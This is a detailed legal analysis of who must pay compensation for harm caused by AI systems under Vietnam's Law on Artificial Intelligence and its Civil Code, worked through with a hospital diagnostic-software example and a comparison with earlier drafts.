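# Liability and compensation for harm caused by AI under Vietnam's AI Law

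## What compensation rules did Vietnam have before the AI Law?

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15), or AI Law, is the country's general statute on developing, supplying and using artificial intelligence (AI). The National Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign parties involved in AI activities in Vietnam, except for activities that serve only national defence, security or cryptography (National Assembly of Viet Nam, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Systems already operating when the law took effect have twelve months to comply in most fields, and eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

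Most of the AI Law's 35 articles concern risk management, state support and supervision. Only part of Article 29 deals with compensation. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to compensate the injured person (whoever suffers the damage and claims compensation) even if the organisation followed every rule. The Civil Code of 2015, whose drafters did not have AI in mind, governs most other questions about compensation.

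Legal scholars had doubted that the Code was enough. Lam and Ha, in *Liability for Non-Contractual Damages in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that someone harmed by an AI product has to work out who caused the damage, sue that party and prove the causal link, at considerable cost and with no certainty of success. In one of their examples, a drug manufacturer orders a robot from an engineering company, which buys the robot's AI from a software company. The AI makes an error in production and the medicine harms patients. Each of the three firms can then blame another. Cham (2025) attributes the difficulty to the technology. AI systems combine components from several sources, take in outside data and keep learning after sale, so people cannot fully predict or explain what the systems do.

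### Roles and risk levels in the AI Law

The AI Law defines the parties in such a chain. A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls its technical methods, training data or parameters. A provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, whether or not it built the system. A deployer uses a system under its control in professional, commercial or service activity, which excludes private, non-commercial use. A user is anyone who interacts directly with a system or uses its outputs.

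These roles depend on what a party does, so one party can hold several. For example, a hospital is the developer, provider and deployer of an X-ray model if it fine-tunes the model on its own scans, puts its own name on the result and uses it to examine patients. The radiologist who reads the output is a user. A clinic that buys a similar tool ready-made from a software company is its deployer, but not its developer or provider.

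The law also sorts AI systems by risk. A high-risk system can cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights and interests, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system can confuse or manipulate users because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Every other system is low-risk. The provider classifies the system before putting it into use, and the deployer takes over that classification. If the deployer makes changes that create new or higher risks, it must work with the provider to reclassify the system.

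Article 29 of the AI Law creates no-fault liability only for high-risk systems, meaning that compensation is owed even if the payer did nothing wrong. Claims for damage from a chatbot or translation tool that is not classified as high-risk still rest mainly on the Civil Code.

### The general rule and the place of fault

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Civil Code* (2015) governs the legal status and conduct of people and organisations. Its Chapter XX covers non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate for damage that does not arise from a breach of contract, which common-law countries call tort liability. Under Article 584, as translated in *Civil code 2015* (2015), anyone who infringes another's life, health, honour, dignity, reputation, property or other lawful rights or interests, and thereby causes damage, must pay compensation. No compensation is due if the damage results from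 force majeure or is wholly the injured person's fault, unless the parties agree otherwise or another law provides otherwise.

These conditions do not include fault by the defendant. The Supreme People's Court of Vietnam's *Resolution No. 02/2022/NQ-HDTP* (2022), which guides the courts on this chapter, does not require it either. The Resolution requires an act that infringes a protected interest, material or mental damage, and a causal link in which the damage is the inevitable result of the act. A claimant who proves all three does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Article 584 does not state who must prove the exceptions, but the defendant has reason to raise and prove them because they remove liability.

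Academic writers often describe the general rule differently, as one based on fault. Nguyen Thi Phuong Cham (cited as both Nguyen and Cham) takes this view in *Compensation Liability in the Product Liability Law* (2023), citing the French, German and Japanese codes, and says liability requires an unlawful act. *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm*, a 2026 journal article, also presents fault as the norm and strict liability as applying only in limited situations.

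The wording of the Code and the court's guidance favour the view that the claimant does not have to prove fault. The disagreement matters for AI. Suppose that a hospital follows every instruction and its diagnostic system still makes an error that nobody could foresee. The hospital owes nothing on the fault-based view, but it may well owe compensation under the wording of Article 584 if a court accepts that its act caused the damage. The patient did nothing wrong, and force majeure is a doubtful defence because the Resolution's examples are a freak tornado and a storm too strong for the precautions taken, which are very different from an error in the defendant's own equipment.

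Under a separate rule in Article 584, the owner or possessor of property pays for damage the property causes, with the same exceptions. The Resolution uses the example of a car to show which of them is liable. An owner who hires a driver still decides how the car is used and remains liable, but if the owner lawfully leases the car out, the lessee makes that decision and is liable instead.

Fault also affects how much a court awards. Article 585 requires full and prompt compensation of actual damage, but allows a reduction for a defendant who was not at fault, or who acted unintentionally, if the damage is too great for their means. This clause implies that some people are liable without fault, although the Code's special rules on dangerous things would be enough to explain it. The injured person's own fault lowers the award too. In the Resolution's example, a driver who lost 100 million dong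 and was half to blame recovers 50 million.

When several people cause the damage, Article 587 makes them jointly liable, so the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them. They divide it among themselves by degree of fault, or equally if the degree of fault can't be determined. Equal shares could easily become the usual outcome for a system built from several companies' data, code and hardware.

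Under Article 597, an organisation must pay for damage its employees cause while performing assigned tasks, and can then seek reimbursement from those at fault. Article 600 applies the same rule to individual employers and to damage caused by apprentices. A hospital is therefore liable when a doctor it employs wrongfully harms a patient by acting on a false AI result.

### Sources of extreme danger

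Article 601 contains the Code's best-known form of no-fault liability. It covers motor vehicles, power transmission systems, operating factories, weapons, explosives, inflammable, toxic and radioactive substances, wild animals and "other sources of extreme danger as prescribed by law". An AI system outside the listed categories is therefore covered only if a legal provision brings it in, even if it is dangerous in the everyday sense.

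The owner is the first person liable. If the owner has lawfully handed possession or use to someone else, that person pays instead, unless the two have agreed otherwise. The Supreme People's Court of Vietnam accepts agreements that make both jointly liable, or that have the owner pay first and the other person repay the owner later, but not agreements meant to evade compensation. An owner who hands the thing over unlawfully, for instance by letting someone they know has no licence drive a car, stays liable.

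Whoever is liable must pay even without fault, with two exceptions. One is damage that the injured person caused entirely and intentionally. The court's example is a thief who knows from a warning sign that the electric current is deadly, steals anyway and dies. This exception is narrower than the one in Article 584, which requires the injured person's fault but not intention. A careless pedestrian may receive less compensation under Article 585 but does not lose the claim.

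The other exception covers force majeure and emergencies, unless another law provides otherwise. An emergency means that someone can avert a real danger only by causing a smaller loss. If a driver following traffic rules swerves to avoid a motorcyclist in the wrong lane and hits a parked motorcycle, the motorcyclist who created the emergency, not the driver, must compensate the parked motorcycle's owner.

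Anyone who unlawfully takes or uses the dangerous thing must compensate for the damage. An owner or lawful possessor whose fault allowed this to happen is jointly liable; without such fault, the unlawful user alone must pay all the compensation. A hacked computer system is an obvious comparison, and the legislature later reproduced much of Article 601, including this rule, in Article 29 of the AI Law.

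### Fitting AI into the old categories

An injured person cannot bring a claim against the AI system itself. As Lam and Ha note, Vietnamese law does not recognise AI as a legal subject, so it cannot be personally responsible for damage. It also has no assets from which to pay compensation. Lam and Ha cite a Ministry of Justice official who counted "the AI entity itself" among the subjects involved, along with its creators, owners and users, but the official was listing who or what is involved, not who owes compensation. The AI Law keeps responsibility with people, since under Article 4 AI serves humans and does not replace human authority and responsibility.

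Article 597 does not help much either, because an AI system is not an employee, even when it does work that an employee used to do. Cham reports that courts abroad have extended employers' liability to cover independent contractors, and that this relaxed approach is still unfamiliar in Vietnam. Cham was writing about ride-hailing and similar platforms, where a person causes the damage, so applying the rule to software would extend it further.

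Treating AI as property looks more promising, because the owner or possessor would then pay under Article 584. The Code defines property as objects, money, valuable papers and property rights, and Lam and Ha leave open whether AI belongs there. They favour treating it as a digital asset under what was then the draft Law on Digital Technology Industry. However, the draft definition they cite covers products that blockchain technology creates, issues, transfers and authenticates, and an ordinary diagnostic model does not use blockchain. It is also unclear who possesses a model that runs on a remote company's servers, since the hospital that subscribes to it controls how its doctors use the answers, while the company controls the model.

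Some AI-equipped machines already count as sources of extreme danger because they are part of something listed in Article 601. Lam and Ha describe a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and a robot that killed a 22-year-old worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015. Under the wording of Article 601, a Vietnamese court could treat the car as a motor vehicle and the robot as part of an operating factory, without deciding anything about AI. Credit-scoring or diagnostic software is not part of anything on the list. Cham notes more broadly that strict liability under existing law covers only certain fields. Russian law, as Lam and Ha describe it, offers a broader model, making a robot's owner liable without fault for activities that put the public at increased danger. Vietnam needed legislation to achieve the same result, and drafters of the AI Law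 at one stage turned to the extreme-danger category.

The last possible basis for compensation was a defective product. Article 608 requires producers, traders and service providers to compensate consumers harmed by their failure to ensure the quality of their goods or services. Vietnam has no separate product liability statute, and Nguyen found the supporting rules scattered and inconsistent. Some articles of the 2010 consumer protection law pointed to strict liability, but another required the producer to disprove fault, which suggests that a producer who was not at fault might escape liability. The law on product quality required fault. Third parties had no direct claim under these product rules, so a pedestrian hit by a defective car would have had to rely on the general provisions. Vietnam has since replaced the 2010 law, but some of Nguyen's doubts about AI do not depend on it.

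One of those doubts is about what counts as a defect. Product liability usually distinguishes manufacturing, design and warning defects, and it is hard to say which of these applies to a system that learned harmful behaviour from data. A producer cannot warn of behaviour that it did not foresee. Producers could also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. With AI, the designers are often the people best able to say what was detectable, and a consumer has little hope of contradicting them. *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm* adds that Vietnamese product rules still focus mainly on tangible goods, and that software updates make it unclear at what point in time a court should assess whether a system is defective. The article's criticism that Vietnam does not yet distinguish high-risk from low-risk AI is out of date since the AI Law,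 but these objections to the older rules still apply.

The debate over how to classify AI reflected a disagreement about who should pay for the harm it causes. According to Cham, the traditional view is that the owner or operator should pay, because they control the thing and profit from it. That argument is weaker for AI, because a hospital or car owner can neither see inside the system nor predict its errors. A European Commission expert group therefore thought it more reasonable to hold the makers liable when nobody had misused the system. But makers also lose influence over a system as it keeps learning, and they can recover the cost of liability through higher prices. Operators still choose what the system is for and where it runs, much as the passenger of a self-driving car chooses the destination and route. The Civil Code has no rule that settles who should pay when AI causes harm.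 After a wrong diagnosis, the hospital would most naturally be liable under Articles 584 and 597. The software's maker might be liable under Article 608 if a court accepted that software is a good and the patient its consumer.

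## Who must pay under Article 29 of the AI Law?

Article 29 of the AI Law bases liability mainly on whether someone broke the rules. Under clause 1, anyone who violates the AI Law or other AI-related rules and causes damage as a result must pay compensation under civil law, on top of any administrative or criminal penalty. Under the no-fault rule in clause 2, the deployer pays if a high-risk system causes damage even though people ran it properly, and may then have a claim for reimbursement against other companies. Clause 3 lists two exemptions from the no-fault rule, and clause 4 covers hacking and other unlawful interference.

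Suppose a Vietnamese hospital uses an AI system to read scans. A local company sells the system under its own brand and is therefore the provider. The foreign company that built and trained the system is the developer. The system misses a tumour, the doctor relies on the result, and the patient's treatment starts too late. The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems does not include diagnostic software, so the no-fault rule probably does not apply to this hospital at present. To show how Article 29 works, the scenarios below first assume that the system is high-risk.

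### If everyone complied

The hospital must pay under Clause 2, which applies when a high-risk system "is managed, operated and used in accordance with regulations but damage still arises" (Official Gazette translation, in Việt Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*). The patient does not have to show that the hospital was careless, and the hospital cannot defend itself by showing that it followed every instruction.

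Vu Thanh Minh, a partner at the law firm LNT & Partners, writes in Conventus Law's *Companies Developing And Using AI In Vietnam* that a hospital using AI-assisted diagnostic software may be a deployer even though it did not develop the model. A deployer must have the system under its control, and a hospital might argue that it does not if the model runs on the vendor's servers. Vu's other examples are a bank using a foreign company's credit-scoring system and an online shop using a third party's chatbot. These examples suggest that controlling how the system is used is enough.

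Clause 2 names only the deployer. A provider pays under this clause only if it is also the deployer or owes the deployer reimbursement. *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes the rule differently, referring to strict liability "even when the provider is fully compliant".

Clause 3 exempts the hospital if the patient caused the damage entirely and intentionally, for example by giving the system false information to obtain drugs. A patient who carelessly forgets to mention an earlier operation can still claim compensation, although a court could probably reduce the award under the Civil Code. The other exemption covers force majeure and emergencies, unless another law provides otherwise. The AI Law does not define these terms, so courts will presumably use their Civil Code meanings. An unexpected error by the model would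 then be unlikely to count as force majeure, and a medical emergency would not automatically qualify for the exemption.

These exemptions match those in Article 601 of the Civil Code, the rule on sources of extreme danger. But Article 601 makes the owner liable by default, whereas clause 2 requires the deployer to pay first, whoever owns the software. An agreement about who compensates the injured person can also affect who pays under Article 601. Under clause 2, an agreement matters only after the deployer has paid, so the hospital probably cannot use its contract with the provider to make the patient claim from the provider instead.

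### Does recourse require an agreement?

English translations differ on when the hospital can get its money back. In the translation on the government's news portal, the hospital, as deployer, may request reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests that it has a right to reimbursement by default but that a contract can limit or exclude this right. The Official Gazette translation allows the request "if there is an agreement between the parties", so a hospital without an agreement has no claim under clause 2.

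The Vietnamese original, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), supports the stricter version. It reads *nếu có thỏa thuận giữa các bên*, literally "if there is an agreement between the parties". The portal marks its translation "For reference only". Ho Thu Trang, a lawyer at YouMe Law, repeats the stricter condition in Nam Dương's newspaper column *Exemption from compensation for damage arising from high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. According to an unsigned commentary on the legal site Conventus Law, the deployer may also seek reimbursement "if contractually agreed".

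Clause 2 is better read as giving no recourse without an agreement. The one reasonable argument for the looser reading is that the sentence would otherwise add little, because a hospital whose contract promises reimbursement could enforce that promise without Article 29. But laws often restate existing rules, so this argument is too weak to outweigh the word "if". The text does not require the parties to have agreed before the damage occurred, although a provider has little reason to accept the cost afterwards.

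Recovering money from the foreign developer is even harder. The hospital usually has a contract only with the local provider, and that contract does not bind the developer. The provider would need its own agreement with the developer to pass the loss on. If the hospital bought the system on standard terms that exclude reimbursement, it bears the whole cost of an error it did not make and could not have detected.

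The Conventus commentary compares the rule to product liability and consumer protection, since "the party closest to the harm pays first". The comparison is loose, because product liability usually makes the producer or seller pay, whereas clause 2 makes the business that uses the product pay. This is simpler for the patient, who knows the hospital and may never have heard of the other two companies. The commentary and Vu both conclude that companies should agree in their contracts how to divide liability.

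### If the hospital broke the operating rules

Suppose the hospital used the system on children, although the provider had designed it for adults. Article 14 requires deployers to operate a high-risk system within its purpose and scope, and users to follow operating procedures and technical instructions, so ignoring the manual can violate the AI Law. If the misuse caused the missed diagnosis, clause 1 makes the hospital pay under the Civil Code, either for its own act or for its doctor's.

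On a literal reading, this hospital is in some ways better off than one that complied. Clause 2 covers only properly run systems, so its strict rules would not apply to a violator. The violator could use the wider defence in Article 584 of the Civil Code, which can succeed if the patient was careless. If a court followed the scholars who think the Code's general rule requires fault, the patient would also have to prove fault by the violator but not by the compliant hospital.

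The difference would usually be small, because breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of fault, and the patient cannot be wholly at fault for damage that results from the hospital's violation. The violator also risks a fine or prosecution.

The literal reading causes more trouble when the violation has nothing to do with the damage. Article 14 also requires deployers to give affected people basic information about how a system works and its risks. Suppose the hospital neglected only this duty. The patient could not rely on clause 1, because the omission did not make the system miss the tumour, or on clause 2, because the hospital did not fully comply. The patient would have only the ordinary Civil Code claim, and the hospital would have avoided the no-fault rule by failing to provide the required information.

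A court could prevent this by reading clause 2 to mean that the deployer pays *even if* it complied. The words "but damage still arises" fit that reading. So does the clause's apparent purpose, since it makes little sense to demand more from a careful hospital than from a careless one. But this reading is an inference, because the clause presents proper operation as a condition and the law does not state what happens when only part of the condition holds.

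### If the provider broke its duties

Providers of high-risk systems have more duties than deployers. They must manage risks and review them when the system changes, control the quality of training and operating data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. If the provider released an update without reviewing its risks, and the update made the system miss more tumours, clause 1 would require the provider to compensate the patient under the Civil Code.

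It is less clear whether the hospital, which did nothing wrong, must also pay under clause 2. The clause requires proper management, operation and use without specifying by whom. Article 14, whose title refers to the "management" of high-risk systems, gives duties to providers, deployers and users, which suggests that clause 2 applies only if all of them complied. If so, the provider's violation means that the no-fault rule does not cover the hospital, and the patient must sue the provider or sue the hospital under the Civil Code. On the opposite reading, only the deployer's conduct matters, so the hospital still pays first. That would protect patients better, because they would not have to investigate a software company before knowing whom to sue.

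If a court finds that the hospital and provider both caused the damage, Article 587 of the Civil Code makes them jointly liable, and they then divide the cost between themselves. The hospital could recover from a provider at fault even if they had not agreed on reimbursement. This assumes clause 2 does not exclude other kinds of recourse, and nothing in its wording does. The agreement requirement would then matter most when nobody is at fault.

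The foreign developer is harder to hold liable under clause 1 because Article 14 gives developers no duties of their own. Article 12, however, requires all parties to keep AI systems safe and reliable and to correct dangerous incidents promptly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must also quickly repair, suspend or recall the system. A developer that knew its system repeatedly missed tumours and did nothing could violate these duties. If the developer only trained a model that makes an unexplained error, the patient would need another basis in the Civil Code. The Conventus commentary agrees that developers are not automatically liable without fault, a contractual commitment or some other legal basis.

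### If hackers altered the system

Under clause 4, a third party who breaks into, takes over or unlawfully interferes with an AI system must pay for the damage. A deployer or provider whose fault allowed the attack is jointly liable with the attacker. If the attacker got in because the hospital left a default password in place, the patient can demand the full sum from the hospital, which can in theory recover the attacker's share. The same applies to a provider that knew of a security hole and did not fix it. If both the hospital and the provider were careless, the patient can demand the full sum from either.

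Clause 4 follows the rule on unlawful use in Article 601 of the Civil Code. It adapts the rule to software by adding the provider, who may never have possessed the hospital's copy but often controls its updates. The clause does not mention the developer, so a foreign developer whose insecure code let the hackers in would be liable only under clause 1 or the Civil Code.

Clause 4 does not expressly cover cases where only the hacker was at fault. The patient could argue that the hospital still owes compensation under clause 2, since the hospital ran the system properly, damage occurred, and hacking is not among the exemptions in clause 3. The hospital could reply that clause 4 is a special rule for attacks and makes deployers liable only if they were at fault. The hospital's argument is probably stronger, because if deployers always had to pay under clause 2, the fault requirement in clause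 4 would be largely pointless for high-risk systems. If the hospital is right, the patient would have a claim only against the hacker, who may be anonymous or abroad.

### Which systems are high-risk?

The AI Law defines high-risk systems broadly, but it requires the government to work out the details and the Prime Minister to issue a list. Under Article 6 of the implementing Decree 142, as reproduced by Nam Dương in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, only systems on that list are high-risk, and all others are medium- or low-risk. A system that reads scans for cancer would therefore have to be listed to count as high-risk, even though it seems to fit the law's definition.

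The list appears in the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated 30 June and in force since 15 August 2026. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), it has 46 entries: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in judicial proceedings. The law firm stresses that a system in one of these sectors counts as high-risk only if it also meets the conditions in its entry.

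The two healthcare entries cover AI in surgical robots and AI in robots that treat a patient's body on a doctor's order without a health professional confirming each adjustment. Software that reads a scan and leaves the decision to a doctor fits neither description, so the hospital in the example appears to fall outside clause 2. This is an inference from the list, but it agrees with Tilleke & Gibbins' view that strict liability applies only to listed systems. The patient could still argue that a decree and a Prime Minister's decision cannot narrow the definition in the law itself, but the law expressly delegates the classification, which weakens this argument.

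Many entries depend on whether a person checks the system's output. A credit-scoring system is high-risk only if it makes the final lending decision without a credit officer's independent approval and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank. A bank can therefore avoid no-fault liability by having an officer approve each loan. This makes errors less likely if the officer examines the application, but if the officer approves whatever the system recommends, a court would have to decide whether the approval was independent. The emphasis on human checks also means, oddly, that a system that assigns aircraft to boarding gates without staff approval is high-risk, while one that helps a doctor look for cancer is not.

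A listed system does not always lead to liability under clause 2 either. Self-driving vehicles are on the list, but someone who uses one privately is not a deployer. A person hit by that car would rely on the Civil Code's rule for motor vehicles. A taxi company using the same car could be liable under both laws. It is also unclear whether clause 2 covers a state agency whose system wrongly stops someone's benefits. Several entries on the list describe such systems, but deployers are those who use AI in professional, commercial or service activity, which does not obviously include government decisions.

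A system that meets the conditions of an entry should be high-risk even if its provider labelled it low-risk, and Decree 142 makes providers legally responsible for the accuracy of their classification. The deployer can also change a system's risk level. If the hospital connected its diagnostic software to a robot that treats patients without confirmation of each adjustment, the combined system could fall under the second healthcare entry. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* gives a similar warning to startups that build other companies' models into their products.

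Clause 2 may not cover some damage that occurred before the list took effect. The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 and Decree 142 on 1 May. The list was still being prepared on 1 May, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). For damage in March and April, a court could apply the law's general definition. From 1 May to 14 August, high-risk status depended on a list that was not yet in force, so it is doubtful that clause 2 covered any system.

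### Medium- and low-risk systems

Clause 2 does not apply to these systems, but clauses 1 and 4 do, because neither mentions a risk level. A patient harmed by hacked low-risk software can therefore claim from a hospital or provider whose fault allowed the attack. If there was no attack, the patient can claim only under the Civil Code unless a violation caused the damage.

Violations are harder to find at these levels because fewer duties apply. Medium-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. According to Viet An Law, Decree 142 excludes systems from this category if they neither interact with the public nor provide content to it. A diagnostic tool that only doctors see is therefore probably low-risk. The detailed operating duties in Article 14 do not apply to it, which leaves the general duty in Article 12 to keep AI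 systems safe and reliable.

The likely outcomes in the hospital example are therefore as follows. If everyone complied, the patient must rely on the Civil Code, and scholars disagree about whether a hospital without fault owes anything under it. If the hospital used the software carelessly, it is liable for its own act or its doctor's. If the provider sold unsafe software, it may be liable under clause 1 for violating Article 12 or under the Code's rules on defective goods. The outcome of the hacking scenario does not change. The hospital does not have to pay under clause 2, so it loses nothing by having no agreement under that clause.

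### Systems already in use

Article 35 gives systems that were in operation before 1 March 2026 a grace period. It lasts 18 months, until 1 September 2027, in healthcare, education and finance, and 12 months, until 1 March 2027, in other fields. Decision 33 applies the same end dates to listed systems that started before 15 August 2026. Listed systems that start within six months after that date must comply before 1 March 2027 in every field. A surgical robot that a hospital began using in July 2026 therefore has six months longer to comply than one it began using in October.

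Neither text states whether a deployer owes no-fault compensation during these periods. Suppose a surgical robot installed in 2024 injures a patient in December 2026, although the hospital followed every rule then binding on it. The grace period postpones "compliance obligations", which naturally refers to duties such as risk management, documentation and conformity assessment. On this reading, the grace period does not postpone compensation, which is owed because of the damage, so clause 2 already applies and the hospital must pay.

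The patient's reading is more convincing than the hospital's, though it remains an interpretation. Article 35 does not mention compensation, and the patient faces the same danger whether the robot is old or new. The hospital could argue that the whole regime applies to older systems only later, because Article 34 brings the law into force on 1 March 2026 "except the relevant provisions of Article 35". It may also seem unfair to impose no-fault liability before the provider has to complete its safety work.

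The grace period matters more directly for clause 1, because a hospital or provider that has not yet completed a postponed duty does not violate the law, and the patient cannot base a claim on that omission. This protection ends if the authorities find that a system risks causing serious damage and order its suspension, since continuing to use it would then be a violation. Viet An Law adds that operators of systems from before March 2026 had to file a notice and a transition plan on the government's AI portal by the end of June. In early June, however, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported that the portal had not opened and that the government had announced no other way to file. A court should hesitate to treat a missing notice as a violation in these circumstances, and in any case the missing notice would not have caused the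 patient's injury.

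## What did the drafts require, and what was dropped?

Article 29 is much shorter than the compensation rules its drafters began with. The October 2025 draft law had more than 50 articles, including three on compensation and disputes. The final law has 35, and 429 of 434 deputies voted for it, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). It omits draft rules that would have helped injured people prove their claims and collect from several companies. It also omits a defence that would have let companies avoid no-fault liability by proving compliance.

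Quốc hội's version 2.0 of 6 October and version 5.0 of 10 October show the original plan. Both bear the name of the National Assembly (Quốc hội), but the Ministry of Science and Technology released the draft law for public comment until 20 October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025). The minister presented a later draft to the National Assembly on 21 November, and the press described its main liability rule.

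| | Version 2.0 (6 October) | Version 5.0 (10 October) | Draft presented on 21 November | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays without fault for high-risk AI | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Deployer |
| Defences | Full risk management | Full risk management; perhaps also the Civil Code exemptions | Civil Code exemptions | Damage entirely and intentionally caused by the injured person; force majeure; emergency |
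| Causation | Court may presume it if the claim is reasonable | Court may presume it after proof of a link | Not reported | No special rule |
| Technical records in court | Duty to disclose; refusal may count against the defendant | Same | Not reported | No special rule |
| Joint liability | Developer, provider and deployer, if no particular party's fault is identifiable | Same | Not reported | Special rule for hacking only; otherwise the Civil Code |
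| Recourse | By fault and control of risk | Same | Not reported | By agreement, on the better reading |
| Insurance | Encouraged | Compulsory for high-risk AI | Not reported | Encouraged |
| Left to the Government | Sanctions, division of liability, disclosure | The same, plus minimum insurance | Not reported | Sanctions only, under Article 29 |

### Compliance as a defence

In both October versions, the provider and deployer of a high-risk system had to compensate for damage it caused unless they proved that they had fully applied the law's risk management measures. The Vietnamese term for this liability is *trách nhiệm pháp lý khách quan*, literally "objective legal liability", which normally means liability without fault. The defence made the rule milder than that. In effect, the drafts presumed that companies had mismanaged the risk unless they proved otherwise, so injured people did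 not have to show that anyone had been careless.

Suppose the hospital's AI system that missed a tumour was high-risk. Under these rules, the patient could have sued both the hospital and the local company that sold the software. If both had complete risk assessments, technical files and logs, neither would have been liable. If only the hospital had them, its own compliance would probably have protected it, although the wording is unclear.

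The timetable made the defence harder to apply. According to Baker McKenzie, the draft law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but its obligations for high-risk systems would apply 18 months later. Unless the liability rule was also to be delayed, companies would have had to prove during those months that they had taken measures the law did not yet require.

Beyond the special rule for high-risk systems, courts were to apply the Civil Code and consider further factors, including the system's risk level, each party's role and control, whether the risk was foreseeable, and what precautions the parties took. Version 5.0 added that courts should separately assess technical, data and governance faults, such as a coding error, a training set with too few scans of children, and a hospital's failure to supervise its staff. This could have helped a court divide the cost between companies, but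 only with expert evidence about which faults made the system fail.

### Proof and access to records

Version 2.0 required the injured person to prove actual damage and its link to the AI system's operation. Another point in the same clause let the court presume causation once the person had proved the damage and shown that the claim was reasonable. The defendant then had to prove that the system had not caused the damage. These two points are hard to reconcile, because a presumption is of little use to someone who must prove the link anyway.

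Version 5.0 resolved the inconsistency against the injured person, who had to prove both the damage and the link before the court could presume causation. The presumption would still have had some value if a "link" (*mối liên hệ*) means less than a "causal relationship" (*mối quan hệ nhân quả*), as the different wording suggests. On that reading, the patient might have had to prove only that the hospital used the system on a scan showing the tumour and that treatment started late. The defendant would then have had to show that the delay had another cause. Under both versions the court could refuse the presumption, so no claimant could have relied on it when deciding whether to sue.

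The rules on disclosure were firmer. The drafts required a developer, provider or deployer that was a defendant to give the court or arbitrators the information needed to check how the system worked and how the company managed its risks. They let the court ask for technical files, training data and logs. If the defendant withheld records without good reason, or supplied false or incomplete ones, the court could have drawn an adverse inference, counting this against the defendant when assessing liability or the degree of fault. This would not have made the defendant lose automatically. The drafts also protected trade secrets, personal data and state secrets, and left the Government to balance that protection against the injured person's access to information.

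People affected by a high-risk system's decision would also have had a right to a reasonable explanation of it, including the input data, how the data was processed and the grounds for the result. A rejected loan applicant could have asked for this before deciding whether to sue. The enacted law, in the National Assembly of Viet Nam translation, gives affected people only basic public information about the system. Article 28 still requires companies to give inspectors their technical files, logs and training data. The enacted law contains neither the presumption nor the adverse inference.

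### Joint liability along the supply chain

Both October versions made the parties in the supply chain, including the developer, provider and deployer, jointly liable if nobody could identify a particular party's fault. The patient could then have demanded the full sum from the hospital, the software seller or the foreign developer. The condition in the October texts differs from the one in Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*, which describes joint liability as applying where "roles blur". The source of an error can remain unknown even when the roles are clear.

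It is uncertain whether the rule applied when nobody was at fault. Read literally, it did, because nobody can identify a fault that does not exist. But companies that had escaped no-fault liability by proving compliance would then have become jointly liable anyway, which would have made their defence almost worthless. The draft makes more sense if the rule applied only when someone was at fault but the evidence did not show who. For example, experts might agree that a careless change to the settings made the system miss tumours, but not on whether the seller or the hospital made the change.

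Whoever paid could recover from the others according to their fault and control over the risk. This right did not depend on a contract, so a hospital that had paid the patient could have claimed directly from a foreign developer it had never dealt with. Baker McKenzie thought fault-based reimbursement, together with encouragement to insure, could make accountability clearer but also increase litigation risk for multinational supply chains.

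A single article of Version 2.0 contained two references sending cases involving general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products, to two separate articles. This duplication suggests hurried drafting. Version 5.0 deleted both references and added a rule for systems that learn beyond their provider's or deployer's control. Liability would have depended on what the parties could reasonably foresee and how they had tried to control the system, while "ensuring fairness" for the injured person. The rule responded to scholars' concern about AI that keeps changing after sale, but it did not settle the hardest case, in which the damage was unforeseeable and the controls were good. Foreseeability and control would then favour the companies, while fairness may favour compensation.

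Version 5.0 would also have made providers and deployers jointly liable for misleading AI content that imitated real people or events, if they had not taken reasonable technical precautions and the content harmed someone's rights. The enacted law kept the duties to mark and label such content but dropped the joint liability. The Civil Code's general rule on people who cause damage together still applies.

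### Extreme danger and compulsory insurance

Version 5.0 came four days after version 2.0 and was stricter on companies in several respects. It treated liability for high-risk AI as a specific case of the Civil Code's rule on sources of extreme danger, which would have removed the doubt about whether software could count as such a source.

However, the new link was hard to reconcile with the compliance defence. The provider of a high-risk AI system could still escape liability by showing compliance, which the owner of a truck cannot do. A court would probably have applied the defence because it was written specifically for AI. The reference to extreme danger would then have done little to make liability stricter, though it might have brought in the Code's exemptions and its rule on unlawful use.

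The insurance rule in Version 5.0 would have made more practical difference. Version 2.0 only encouraged parties to arrange liability insurance or a compensation fund. Version 5.0 required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to have liability insurance or equivalent financial security, and the Government to set the minimum cover. Developers did not have to have either, even though they could be jointly liable. Article 14 of the enacted law again only encourages insurance.

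Version 5.0 also allowed the maximum compensation for damage caused by high-risk systems to exceed the Civil Code's usual level, for deterrence and fairness. The Code already requires full compensation for actual damage, so this would mainly have affected its caps on compensation for mental suffering. The draft gave no amount or formula, and the enacted law has no equivalent provision.

### The reversal between October and December

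By November the compliance defence had apparently been dropped. The draft that Minister Nguyen Manh Hung presented on 21 November treated damage from high-risk systems as damage from a source of extreme danger. VietNamNet reported that providers and operators could have to pay compensation even if they were not at fault, subject to the exemptions in civil law. A second VietNamNet article describes the rule in the same way, and neither article mentions a defence based on risk management.

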